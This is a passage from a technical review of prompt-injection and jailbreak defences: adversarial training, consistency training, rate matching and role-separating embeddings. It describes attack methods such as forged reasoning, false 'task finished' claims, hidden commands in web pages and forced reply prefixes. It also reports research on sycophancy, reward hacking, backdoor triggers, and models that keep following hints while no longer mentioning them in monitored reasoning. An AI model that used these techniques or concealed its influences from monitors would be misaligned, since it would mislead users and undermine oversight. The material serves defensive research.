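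The number of attempts explains most of the remaining difference. If each attempt had a 0.05% chance of success, an attacker making 15 independent attempts would succeed less than 0.8% of the time, so extra attempts alone can't explain the difference between the first and last rows. But at 3.1% per attempt, the same calculation gives about 38%. The measured rate is lower, at 20.0%, which would happen if Sol's weaknesses were concentrated in certain scenarios.

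OpenAI's figure and the outside one nearly agree when the comparison is limited to single attempts at indirect attacks. Familiarity with GPT-Red's attacks could still have an effect, because two differences between the tests could cancel out. GPT-Red could revise its attacks against the model, while Gray Swan's were fixed, which should raise GPT-Red's success rate. But GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, which should lower it. OpenAI's own tests showed clear improvement with each release, whereas Sol did hardly any better on the Gray Swan test than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, which scored 20.8% within 15 attempts. This suggests that familiarity matters.

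A fairer test would give an outside attacker the same scenarios, tools, and number of attempts as GPT-Red. If the outsider succeeded much more often than GPT-Red, Sol's resistance would be partly specific to GPT-Red. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* also calls for independent testing and notes that OpenAI's percentages measure how often attempts succeeded in its own environments, not the chance of a breach in actual use.

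### More attacks, weaker defence

If familiarity with one attacker is a problem, collecting more of that attacker's successful attacks may not help. The November 2026 PIPETTE study tested this with two published attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer. Each tool attacked Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282.

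He and colleagues then trained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies against three attack methods that neither had encountered in training. Two of the methods could revise their attacks, with about 250 attempts per task. Counting whichever attack worked best, the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection failed on 19 of 40 test tasks, compared with 11 for the other copy.

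They repeated the comparison with Llama 3.1 8B and with supervised fine-tuning in place of reinforcement learning. The last column of the table is for a third attack tool, PIPETTE-Red, which they built. Each figure is the number of tasks, out of 40, that the most effective of the three attacks hijacked.

| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE-Red's attacks |
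|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuning | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuning | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith's collection was larger in every row and gave the weaker defence in three of the four. But two of those three differences were only one or two tasks. Even the gap between 19 and 11 would occur by chance about one time in ten if the two copies were equally vulnerable and the tasks independent. The results are good evidence that a larger collection doesn't guarantee a better defence, but not that it usually makes the defence worse.

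The 40 tasks were also unusually hard to defend. He and colleagues chose them from tasks on which simple attacks had already hijacked the unprotected Qwen3-4B, because making about 250 attempts on every task would have cost too much. The failure rates therefore describe known weak points and are a poor guide to how often an agent would fail on ordinary tasks.

He et al. attribute PISmith's result at least partly to poor coverage. If an attack tool succeeds in misleading an agent by claiming that the user's task is finished, it may reuse that claim on hundreds of tasks. Each success adds to the count, but the defender learns to resist only one trick. Both tools have a mechanism meant to encourage variety, but it responds to wording. RL-Hammer's developers had found that it could earn its variety reward by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text. *AutoPI* (2026) also notes that attackers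 tend to game such rewards, and reports the diversity of techniques separately.

PIPETTE-Red tries to measure variety by technique. A language model describes how each successful attack redirects the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. The system then condenses these descriptions into a "dictionary" of up to 32 basic techniques, which it rebuilds at regular intervals. Another model grades how fully the known techniques explain each new attack, which gives an explainability score *ES* from 0 to 1. The attacker receives an extra reward of

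$$r_{\text{cov}} = A\,(1 - ES)$$

A working attack with a new technique might have an *ES* of 0.1 and earn an extra 0.9. A reworded version of the same attack might then have an *ES* of 0.95 and earn only an extra 0.05. A failed attack earns nothing however original it is, because *A* is 0.

By this score, RL-Hammer's collection on Qwen3-4B accounted for about 20% of one set of unseen attacks and soon stopped improving, while PIPETTE-Red's reached about 60%. However, nobody has checked the grading model against human judgement. PIPETTE-Red also collected the most attacks of the three (8,299 on Qwen3-4B), which may partly explain its better defence. To isolate the effect of coverage, researchers would need to train copies of a model on equal numbers of attacks that use different numbers of techniques.

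Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* recommends that buyers ask vendors how many distinct techniques their tests covered instead of how many attacks succeeded. OpenAI hasn't published such a count for GPT-Red. The evidence that GPT-Red's attacks vary comes from the experiment with nine defenders and the researchers' own reading of the attacks.

### Keeping the agent useful

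The lowest numbers in the PIPETTE table are for fine-tuning, but some of the fine-tuned models had also become less capable. Llama 3.1 8B originally completed 40.2% of harmless tasks. It completed 15.5% after fine-tuning on RL-Hammer's attacks, 16.5% after fine-tuning on PISmith's and 29.9% after fine-tuning on PIPETTE-Red's. An agent that completes fewer tasks of any kind will also complete fewer of the attacker's.

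Reinforcement learning preserved more of this ability in most cases, but the defender receives only a single reward of 0 or 1 at the end of a long task, which might contain hundreds of tokens. It gets the same 0 for uploading the password file as for ignoring the attack and then abandoning the summary, although the two mistakes need opposite corrections.

PIPETTE's own training method therefore also scores individual tokens. During training, the developer knows exactly which text is the injection and can insert a note that quotes it. One version of the note, *z*<sup>+</sup>, tells the model to ignore the quoted text, and the other, *z*<sup>−</sup>, tells it to follow the text. For each token *y<sub>j</sub>* that the model produced without a note, after the context *H*, the score is

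$$\ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y_j \mid H, z^{+}, y_{<j})}{\pi_\theta(y_j \mid H, z^{-}, y_{<j})}$$

Suppose a token that begins an upload command would have probability 0.02 with the first note and 0.60 with the second. Its score is ln(0.02/0.60), or about −3.4, so training makes it less likely. A token that continues the summary would score above zero. (The method also subtracts the average score and limits extreme values.)

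The method also trains the model to check in its reasoning, before it acts, whether the latest tool output contains an instruction and whether each planned tool call serves the user's task. With both additions, Qwen3-4B completed 65.0% of harmless tasks, compared with 61.9% before any training. On gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI had already trained on the instruction hierarchy, the strongest search hijacked 37 of the 40 hard tasks before this training and 4 afterwards. The attacker in these searches was a model with only four billion parameters, and He and colleagues warn that an attacker with a larger budget might achieve more.

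### Roles or a longer list of attacks

These results don't show whether adversarial training teaches models to perceive roles or only to recognise more attacks. In one published example of its reasoning, GPT-5.6 dismisses an instruction as untrusted because it came from a tool's output. A model that perceives roles should reason this way, but a model could also write that sentence after noticing that the text resembled a familiar attack. The large fall in forged-reasoning attacks could also come from recognition, since OpenAI's attackers had been producing them for several model generations.

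The importance of coverage is also consistent with either account. A model that memorises attacks needs to see every technique, and one that could learn roles might still need variety, because if it trains on only a few techniques, recognising them is an easier way to earn the reward than learning roles.

OpenAI sorted its held-out attacks by strength, dataset and domain, so the same technique could appear in both training and testing. A better test would exclude one entire technique from training. For example, researchers could remove all forged reasoning from the training attacks, then test the model against an adaptive attacker that uses only forged reasoning. A model that perceives roles should resist this technique about as well as the ones it trained on, while a model that relies on memory should do much worse.

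They could also adapt the test by Zverev and colleagues and put one harmless sentence, such as a request to reply in French, in a user message in some trials and in a web page in others. The measure is the difference

$$\Pr(\text{model complies} \mid \text{user message}) - \Pr(\text{model complies} \mid \text{web page})$$

Perfect role perception gives a difference of 1. Because the sentence doesn't look like an attack, a model that only recognises attacks will probably comply in both cases, giving a difference close to 0.

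Outsiders could run the second test on GPT-5.6, but they can't inspect its internals. They can do both with gpt-oss-20b. Before this training, role probes measured high Userness for user-style text in its tool messages. If the same probes, refitted to the version that He and colleagues trained, measured much lower Userness, the training would have changed how the model perceives roles. If Userness stayed high while attacks kept failing, the model would be resisting in some other way. It might be recognising the attacks or relying on the check that each tool call serves the user's task. That check can stop an upload even when the model is wrong about who asked for it.

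## Training for the same response to clean and altered prompts

Adversarial training improves stability indirectly, by correcting whatever failures the attacker finds, while consistency training optimises for it directly. The developer alters a prompt in a way that should make no difference, then trains the model to respond to the altered version as it responds to the clean one. The model's own response to the clean prompt is the training target, so nobody has to write one.

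### The objective

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, write the general objective as

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\tau_1,\tau_2}\Bigl[\,d\bigl(f_\theta(x,\tau_1),\; f_\theta(x,\tau_2)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

Here *x* is a prompt, and τ<sub>1</sub> and τ<sub>2</sub> are two ways of presenting it, drawn from a developer-chosen source of perturbations. The function *f<sub>θ</sub>* gives the quantity that should be the same for both, and *d* measures the disagreement.

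Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, give a simple pair. The clean prompt asks for 2 + 2 and offers (A) 4 or (B) 5. The altered prompt puts a sentence in front saying that a maths expert usually answers (B). Suppose the model picks (A) with probability 0.98 on the clean prompt and 0.60 on the altered one. If the two answer probabilities should agree and KL divergence measures the disagreement, the loss is

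$$0.98 \ln\frac{0.98}{0.60} + 0.02 \ln\frac{0.02}{0.40} \approx 0.42 \text{ nats}$$

Training changes the weights to move the altered prompt's 0.60 towards the clean prompt's 0.98. The versions described below keep the response to the clean prompt fixed, because otherwise the model could also make the two responses match by getting the clean question wrong more often.

The formula does not specify that 4 is the right answer or that the added sentence is irrelevant, so the developer has to choose alterations that carry no authority or relevant meaning. This is easy to get wrong. In one of Africa and Mani's example pairs, the user asks in the clean prompt what to do with a small emergency fund, and the altered prompt adds that the user will take significant risks for higher returns. That is a legitimate preference, so a model trained to give the same advice in both cases would violate the third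 condition of the working definition.

### Four quantities to hold constant

Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) holds the output text constant. The original model answers the clean prompt *x*, and supervised fine-tuning then teaches it to give the same response *y* to the altered prompt *x′*:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCT}} = -\sum_{j} \ln \pi_\theta(y_j \mid x', y_{<j})$$

The token for (A) adds 0.51 to the loss if its probability after the altered prompt is 0.60, but only 0.02 if its probability is 0.98. The loss covers only the tokens of the response, so the two prompts don't have to line up token by token. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on one kind of misleading cue. Biased reasoning fell by 86% on new tasks with that cue and by 37% on average with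 other kinds of cues.

Activation consistency training (ACT), which Irpan and colleagues introduced, works on the residual stream, meaning the activations that each layer passes on to the next. They first tried patching. When they copied the clean prompt's activations into a run on the altered prompt, Gemma 2 2B avoided the suggested wrong answer 86% of the time, up from 49%. Patching one layer gave only 65%. ACT trains the model to produce the clean activations by itself:

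$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ACT}} = \operatorname*{mean}_{\ell,t}\; \bigl\lVert h_{\ell,t}(x') - h^{0}_{\ell,t}(x) \bigr\rVert^2$$

Here *h* is the activation at layer ℓ and token *t*, and *h*<sup>0</sup> comes from a frozen copy of the original model. The altered prompt is longer, so ACT compares only the longest run of identical tokens at the end of the two prompts. In the arithmetic example, the question follows the hint, so every token in the question has a counterpart. If the hint came after the question, little more than the closing markers would match.

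Gautam and colleagues added two more versions. Both align the shared text by character position, wherever it appears in the prompt. Both also train low-rank adapters on the attention matrices and switch them off to get the clean reference.

MLP consistency training (MLPCT) takes its name from the multilayer perceptron, another term for the feed-forward block. It compares *m*, the vector inside that block just before the block converts it back to the size of an activation:

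$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MLPCT}} = \operatorname*{mean}_{\ell,t}\left(1 - \frac{m_{\ell,t}(x')\cdot m^{0}_{\ell,t}(x)}{\lVert m_{\ell,t}(x')\rVert\,\lVert m^{0}_{\ell,t}(x)\rVert}\right)$$

The feed-forward weights stay frozen, so the model can lower this loss only by changing what attention brings into the block.

Attention consistency training (AttCT) compares the attention weights themselves. For each head *k* and shared token *t*, it takes the distribution *a* of weights over the tokens that the head draws on:

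$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AttCT}} = \operatorname*{mean}_{\ell,k,t}\; \mathrm{JSD}\bigl(a^{0}_{\ell,k,t}(x),\, a_{\ell,k,t}(x')\bigr)$$

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P,M) + \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q,M), \qquad M = \tfrac12(P+Q)$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is symmetric and never exceeds ln 2, so it stays finite even when a head puts weight on a token in one prompt and none in the other.

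### Results on Gemma and Gemini

Irpan and colleagues tested BCT and ACT on four Gemma models and on Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning switched off. For sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong, they trained the models on questions where the user prefers a wrong answer and tested them on MMLU questions. The table shows how often each model avoided the suggested answer.

| Model | Untrained | BCT | ACT |
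|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |

Gemini had less room to improve, and the improvement from ACT is within the margin of error. Its accuracy on unaltered questions fell from 90.3% to 89.1% with BCT and 87.8% with ACT. When the target responses came from the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo, accuracy fell to 66.4%, which is a good reason to train a model on its own responses.

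For jailbreaks, they kept only harmful requests that the model refused in plain form but answered inside a jailbreak. The table below shows the results for Gemini. The last two columns use harmless requests written to look harmful. The table also includes a model trained with DPO to prefer the response to the clean prompt over the response to the jailbreak.

| Training | Attack success, ClearHarm | Attack success, WildguardTest | Harmless answered, XSTest | Harmless answered, WildJailbreak |
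|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| BCT | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| ACT | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| DPO | 3.5% | 8.1% | 83.7% | 63.8% |

BCT stopped nearly all the ClearHarm attacks, but Gemini then refused 27% of the harmless WildJailbreak requests, compared with 2% before. The data selection probably contributed, because every target response was a refusal and a model could therefore lower its loss by refusing anything in a jailbreak-style wrapper. Adding harmless requests in the same wrappers, paired with the answers the model gives to the plain versions, would penalise that shortcut. Irpan and colleagues expect such data to help, but they did not test it.

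They also point out that these requests are not typical of what users ask, and that some BCT settings reduced helpfulness less but also improved safety less. Gemma 3 27B lost less helpfulness. ClearHarm attack success fell from 76.4% to 11.0%, while the share of harmless requests answered stayed at 93.0% on XSTest and fell from 97.1% to 89.4% on WildJailbreak. The attacks were fixed and included some seen in training, so an adaptive attacker could have a considerably higher success rate than 2.9%.

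### Text or activations?

Gautam and colleagues compared all four versions on five open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. They measured a hint's effect as how much it raised the probability of the suggested answer. The first two columns show how much of that effect remained after training. The last column shows how often the models agreed with users' stated views, where 50% would mean no sycophancy.

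| Training | Hint effect left, held-out test | Hint effect left, MMLU | Agreement with stated views |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| BCT | 78% | 95% | 78% |
| ACT | 4% | 3% | 80% |
| MLPCT | 19% | 10% | 84% |
| AttCT | 1.9% | 8.5% | 84% |

AttCT almost removed the effect of hints on the held-out test, yet its models still agreed with users' views 84% of the time. The training works much better against hints in multiple-choice questions than against sycophancy in general. BCT's lower figure of 78% in the last column is mostly due to Gemma 3 27B, which dropped from 91.7% to 46.2%, while the other four models stayed above 82%.

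BCT did far worse in the experiments of Gautam and colleagues than in those of Irpan and colleagues, and it did not reduce jailbreaks on average. The BCT models in the later study may have learned less, because Gautam and colleagues trained small adapters, while Irpan and colleagues updated the attention weights directly and tuned the learning rate for each method. AttCT lowered average attack success on ClearHarm from 35% to 27%, which is slightly surprising because attention to a jailbreak's wrapper had not predicted compliance. But AttCT raised attack success from 6% to 27% on Qwen3 4B, which had been refusing almost everything.

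BCT did best on failures that affect a whole response. In one, the prompt contains innocuous biographical facts about a person, and the model starts to answer as that person. Before this training, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model adopted harmful personas such as Stalin 93% of the time when the prompt contained the most facts. After BCT on 200 examples built from facts about Hitler, it adopted none of the 44 personas tested. MLPCT also prevented adoption, but the model trained with it gave worse answers to questions about power and other people's lives when the facts described benign figures such as Einstein. Neither result shows whether the model can still play a character when a user openly asks it to.

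In a forced-prefix attack, the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply, such as an enthusiastic agreement to help. This requires an interface that lets the user write part of the assistant's message. The prefix raised compliance with harmful requests by 52 percentage points on Llama 3.1 8B and 36 on Gemma 3 27B. BCT reduced both increases to zero on a set of 50 requests. AttCT reduced Llama's increase to 46 points and left Gemma's at 36, while ACT reduced Llama's to 50 and raised Gemma's to 80.

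The activation-level methods fail here because a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. The shared tokens all precede the forced words, so their activations are the same in both runs and there is no difference for the loss to reduce. In this experiment, BCT compares the model's clean prediction for the start of its reply with its predictions at every position along the forced words, which is where the attack takes effect.

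BCT has also worked against learned triggers. When developers fine-tune a model on harmful data, they can add a system prompt describing the bad behaviour, so that the model shows that behaviour mainly when the prompt, now a trigger, is present. In the experiment with advice on extreme sports, three models with 8 to 32 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 29–40% of the time when the prompt was restored. BCT with fewer than 200 of each model's own clean responses brought this rate close to zero. It also worked against paraphrases of the trigger, though in two other datasets a system prompt that openly asked for malice still had some effect.

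### Repeated rejection and transfer

Gautam and colleagues also tested what happens when a user rejects every answer for 20 turns without giving a reason. Gemma 3 27B increasingly produces text that reads as distressed. The table gives the share of replies at turn 20 that a judging model scored at least 5 out of 10 for distress.

| Training | Open-ended requests | Maths puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.4% | 89.3% |
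| Ordinary fine-tuning | 78.4% | 46.7% |
| BCT | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ACT | 89.6% | 86.7% |
| AttCT | 84.8% | 90.7% |
| MLPCT | 88.8% | 94.7% |

All three activation-level methods made the replies worse on open-ended requests. On maths puzzles, they also raised the average score over the whole conversation, from 4.5 to between 5.3 and 6.1, although ACT's share at turn 20 fell slightly. Fine-tuning of any kind may have caused some of the damage on open-ended requests, since ordinary fine-tuning also raised the rate there. In five of six comparisons, however, the activation-level methods made the model somewhat less likely to use a self-deletion command offered in the system prompt.

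Gautam and colleagues attribute the failure to poor alignment between the clean and altered prompts. The clean prompt contains only the original question, so nothing in it corresponds to the rejected answers and the user's replies. Many sets of activations satisfy the loss, but few of them lead to a calm reply. BCT avoids this problem because it trains the model to produce the calm reply directly.

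To study transfer, they trained Gemma 3 27B against one failure at a time and tested it on others.

| Trained against | Hint effect left | Average distress, maths (0–10) | Rise in compliance from forced prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 4.50 | 52 points |
| Hints, with MLPCT | 4% | 5.91 | 34 points |
| Jailbreaks, with BCT | 42% | 0.81 | 34 points |
| Repeated rejection, with BCT | 94% | 0.54 | 40 points |

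Training on jailbreaks more than halved the effect of hints, although no training example contained one. But attack success on ClearHarm stayed at about 50%, so the benefit can't come from a general resistance to jailbreaks. Training on hints helped against forced prefixes but increased distress under rejection. Training against repeated rejection moved a ClearHarm score from 0.49 to 0.87, but it is unclear whether this was an improvement, because the paper's main text describes it as a rise in successful attacks and the appendix as a rise in refusals. All of these results come from one model.

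After BCT against repeated rejection, the model resisted harmful personas better when the biographical facts came before the question, but worse when they came after it. Its average alignment score rose from 52.6 to 62.5 out of 100 in the first case and fell from 77.8 to 48.0 in the second. The training therefore reversed which placement did more damage, from facts placed first to facts placed last.

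The two families of methods also change a model in different ways. In Gemma 3 4B, ACT, MLPCT and AttCT shifted activations in similar directions, while BCT shifted them in a largely unrelated direction. So far, combining methods has not produced the benefits of both. Gemini performed about as well when trained with ACT and BCT together as with BCT alone, and chaining two activation-level methods rarely worked better than using the better one alone.

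### When the clean response is bad

Consistency training uses the model's response to the clean prompt as its standard, so if a model tells users what they want to hear even without a hint, the training can reinforce the habit. Irpan and colleagues guarded against this by discarding examples in which the clean response was unsafe.

Africa and Mani applied consistency training to seven open models that they had first fine-tuned to misbehave in one of four ways. The table gives the average change in the rate of misbehaviour, in percentage points, for models with 7 to 20 billion parameters.

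| Induced misbehaviour | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) | −48.5 | −55.2 |
| Emergent misalignment (broad harm after training on narrow bad advice) | −17.5 | −17.2 |
| Reliance on a spurious clue | −13.2 | +9.5 |
| Sycophancy | +10.0 | +18.8 |

Sycophancy fell in only 2 of 20 runs with ACT. With BCT it fell in 7 of 20, which could be chance. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training reinforces behaviour that is already stable and weakens behaviour that is fragile. The sycophantic responses followed a fixed pattern of validation and praise, whereas the reward hacks varied widely.

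Africa and Mani attribute the apparent conflict with Irpan and colleagues mainly to the starting model, since their sycophantic models often misbehaved on clean prompts too. This explanation may be incomplete, because their example of a clean prompt only asks for the greatest common divisor of two numbers and gives the model no opinion to agree with. In their tests of five other consistency methods, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in base Llama models but barely changed in the instruction-tuned versions, so ordinary chat models may be at less risk.

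They also ran a general test of compliance with harmful requests, which the training had not targeted. The average score rose from 0.003 to 0.113, and scores increased in 489 of 494 runs. A developer who tests only the behaviour that consistency training was meant to fix would miss this increase.

### Hidden influence and rate matching

BCT can also make a model's reasoning less informative. The clean response never mentions the hint, because the clean prompt doesn't contain one. Training the model to reproduce that response penalises any mention of the hint, even a sentence explaining why to ignore it. The model may then keep following hints but stop mentioning them.

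Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, measured how often Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b mentioned a cue, counting only questions where adding it had switched the model's answer to the suggested one. After BCT, both models mentioned the cue much less often. Control models, fine-tuned in the same way on clean prompts alone, mentioned it about as often as before, so the consistency objective caused the drop. A developer who monitors an agent's reasoning for signs of manipulation could therefore miss cases where the agent is still being manipulated.

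Their alternative, rate matching, holds only a chosen behaviour constant. The model produces many responses to each prompt, and a classifier marks each one with *T* = 1 if it follows the hint and *T* = 0 if not. Let *p* be the share that choose the hinted answer on the clean prompt and *p′* the share on the altered one. Reinforcement learning then gives response *i* to the altered prompt the reward

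$$r_i = -(p' - p)(T_i - p')$$

If the rates are 5% on the clean prompt and 40% on the altered one, a response that follows the hint gets a reward of −0.35 × 0.60 = −0.21, and one that resists it gets −0.35 × (−0.40) = +0.14. Once the rates match, both responses get zero reward. The formula doesn't include the reasoning, so the model can discuss the hint freely.

Rate matching worked about as well as BCT on Llama with kinds of cue left out of training. With these cues, it also reduced hint-following on gpt-oss-20b, where BCT's average improvement disappeared. BCT worked better on the kind of cue used in training. Rate matching preserved mentions of the cue in most cases, but gpt-oss-20b mentioned the trained cue significantly less often. Imran and colleagues acknowledge that rewarding only outcomes can still affect reasoning indirectly. The method used 64 training questions but needed 256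 responses to each, 16,384 in all.

Rate matching comes closer than BCT to what interpretive stability requires. Suppose *T* marks whether the web-page assistant uploads a file. Equal rates are then the condition that Semantic-Faithful Control imposes on that control output, and the wording of the summary can vary. The method also doesn't need a clean prompt, since the developer can move the rates for a group of related prompts towards their average or lowest rate. But if the clean prompt's rate is bad, matching it preserves the bad behaviour.

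### Scale and use in production

The most capable model in these studies is Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is more than a year old and whose size Google hasn't published. The largest open model trained with BCT has 32 billion parameters. The largest has 27 billion for ACT, MLPCT and AttCT, and 20 billion for rate matching. Africa and Mani used models with up to 70 billion parameters, but only with other methods.

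None of the five papers reports that a developer uses any of these four methods, or rate matching, in production. Irpan and colleagues say only that BCT would probably be easier to implement in production than ACT, because BCT needs no access to activations. Africa and Mani point to related techniques in the published training of Llama, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5, but those techniques choose among several responses to the same prompt, so they don't train a model to ignore an alteration.

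The studies also leave out prompt injection through tools. A developer could pair a web page with a copy containing a hidden command and train the assistant to produce the same summary from both. OpenAI's first instruction-hierarchy training and Meta-SecAlign already use a similar method. Unless the developer varies where and how the command appears, the assistant could learn the same kind of shortcut as SecAlign's models.

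## Separate representations for instructions and data

The training methods described so far change the transformer's weights but not its structure, so the model still has to infer from context where each piece of text came from. Pant and colleagues argue that no method of this kind can guarantee Semantic-Faithful Control, the requirement that untrusted texts with the same meaning lead to the same control outputs. Other researchers have changed the structure so that a word on a web page enters the model as a different vector from the same word in a user's request.

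### The inseparability theorem

The proof starts with provenance, meaning the source of a piece of text. Suppose an observer sees one activation and has to decide whether it came from trusted or untrusted text. If both are equally likely in advance, the lowest error rate that any classifier can reach is

$$P_e = \tfrac12\bigl(1 - \mathrm{TV}(P_T, P_U)\bigr)$$

Here *P<sub>T</sub>* and *P<sub>U</sub>* are the distributions of activations from trusted and untrusted text. TV is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of activations. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. At a distance of 0.98, the best possible classifier has an error of ½(1 − 0.98) = 0.01, so it mislabels one activation in a hundred.

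An ordinary transformer gives a token the same embedding wherever it appears, so instructions and data will always have some overlap at the embedding layer. Pant and colleagues compared a collection of system prompts with 50,000 user messages and found that 62–82% of the distinct tokens in the system prompts also occurred in the user messages, depending on the tokeniser.

The next step in the proof is that a model must give a page some weight in the attention sum to be able to summarise it, so untrusted text enters the calculation that produces control outputs.

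An attacker can write the same request in a practically unlimited number of ways. (With its vocabulary and context window, a gpt-oss model can receive about 10<sup>695,000</sup> different full-length prompts.) Training covers a tiny share of the possible encodings, and correct behaviour on that share doesn't guarantee correct behaviour on the rest. Because the model can't perfectly filter text by source or keep it out of the calculation, it depends on what it learned in training, which will always miss some encodings. Pant and colleagues conclude that no mechanism working only inside the shared pipeline can guarantee Semantic-Faithful Control.

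### How much the theorem proves

The theorem rules out a guarantee but doesn't give a failure rate, so it doesn't distinguish a model that follows one injection in 2,000 from one that follows nearly all of them.

The 1% in the example isn't an attack success rate either. A model can lower the error by combining evidence from many tokens from the same source, but an attacker can choose text that resembles a trusted source. If imitation reduced the distance from 0.98 to 0.5, the error would rise to 25%. Pant and colleagues give a version of the formula for such attackers but don't measure the distance in any real model.

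Their wording also overstates what they prove. The proof ends with the claim that Semantic-Faithful Control fails for some pair of encodings, but the earlier steps show only that training doesn't ensure that it holds. An assistant that refuses everything is a counterexample, because it can run on an ordinary transformer, with web pages entering the attention sum as usual, and still make the same decision for every encoding. The argument does support the claim that correct behaviour on training examples can't certify a useful model.

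The same is true of almost any function learned from examples. A spam filter that has sorted ten million emails correctly may still misclassify the next one, and shared embeddings wouldn't be the cause. Separate embeddings wouldn't provide a guarantee either if the model had to learn from examples how to use them.

The argument for later layers is weaker still. Activations there also depend on the surrounding text, including the role tags, so the proof must assume that activations from trusted and untrusted text overlap. To support this assumption, Pant and colleagues measured the maximum mean discrepancy between the activations of 300 system prompts and 300 user messages in Llama 3.1 8B. The discrepancy rose from 0.61 at the embedding layer to 0.91 at layer 8, then fell to 0.76 at layer 31. But two distributions can have a discrepancy of 0.76 without overlapping at all. The two sets of texts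 also covered different topics, so part of the discrepancy reflects their content.

Pant and colleagues add that a model with fully separate activations couldn't process user input in the same space as instructions. The ASIDE models described below are evidence against this, because a simple probe can distinguish instructions from data without error in their first layers, and most of them are still about as useful as ordinary models.

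The UK's National Cyber Security Centre takes a similar position on less formal grounds. David C warns that people who remember SQL injection may expect a fix like parameterised queries, but he thinks there is a good chance prompt injection will never have one. He calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he thinks they can only reduce how often a language model is tricked and how much harm results. He suggests that an application that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be the wrong use for a language model. His judgement is about current models, so it claims less than the theorem and is easier to defend.

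### Giving data its own embeddings

Instructional Segment Embedding (ISE), which Wu and colleagues proposed in 2024, learns one vector for each role and adds it to the embedding of every token in that role. Unlike a role tag, this vector marks every token of a long page. Whoever wrote the page can't forge it, because the software assigns roles outside the text.

Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, rotate the embeddings of data and leave those of instructions as they are. Their method divides the numbers in an embedding into pairs and turns each pair by 90 degrees:

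$$(x_1, x_2) \;\mapsto\; (-x_2, x_1)$$

Suppose "send" has the two-number embedding (3, 1). In the user's request it stays (3, 1), but on a web page it is rotated by 90 degrees to (−1, 3). The two vectors have the same length and are perpendicular, since 3 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 0. If "email" is (2, 2), its data version is (−2, 2). The dot product of "send" and "email" is 3 × 2 + 1 × 2 = 8 among instructions and (−1) × (−2) + 3 × 2 = 8 among data. The rotation therefore preserves the relationships between words that the model learned in pre-training.

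The rotation is fixed, so it adds no weights to learn. A second embedding table for data would double the size of the embedding layer, and training it would require a lot of text with a role label on every token. Zverev and colleagues tried eight angles from 22.5 to 180 degrees on Qwen3 8B, and 90 degrees gave the best separation.

The researchers fine-tuned six pretrained models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on about 52,000 ordinary instruction-following examples, none of which contained an attack. For comparison, they also trained ISE versions and ordinary versions of the same models. The prompts for the ordinary versions used special tokens and an explanation to mark the data.

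To measure the effect, they used the separation (SEP) and utility scores from the earlier study with the question about crows. Each of the 9,160 test items contains a small extra task, called a probe. Utility is the share of probes that the model carries out when they appear among the instructions. SEP is the share of those carried-out probes that the model ignores when they appear in the data. The table gives both scores for four of the six models.

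| Model | SEP, ordinary | SEP, ISE | SEP, ASIDE | Utility, ordinary | Utility, ASIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 68.7% | 68.5% | 81.0% | 38.8% | 39.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 67.3% | 62.2% | 80.9% | 60.3% | 61.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.8% | 41.9% | 64.1% | 71.7% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 45.3% | 34.7% | 71.4% | 58.9% | 66.3% |

ASIDE raised the SEP score of all six models, with gains ranging from 12.3 points for Llama 2 7B to 44.1 for Mistral 7B. ISE gave no consistent gain. But Mistral's utility fell from 45.0% to 25.3%, so the model with the largest gain also carried out the fewest probes when they were given as instructions. Zverev and colleagues attribute the fall to a brittle test, since Mistral did slightly better on another measure of usefulness.

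The ASIDE version of Qwen3 still fails often, despite its much-improved score. It carried out about 6,070 probes when they appeared as instructions and about 1,740 of the same probes when they appeared as data.

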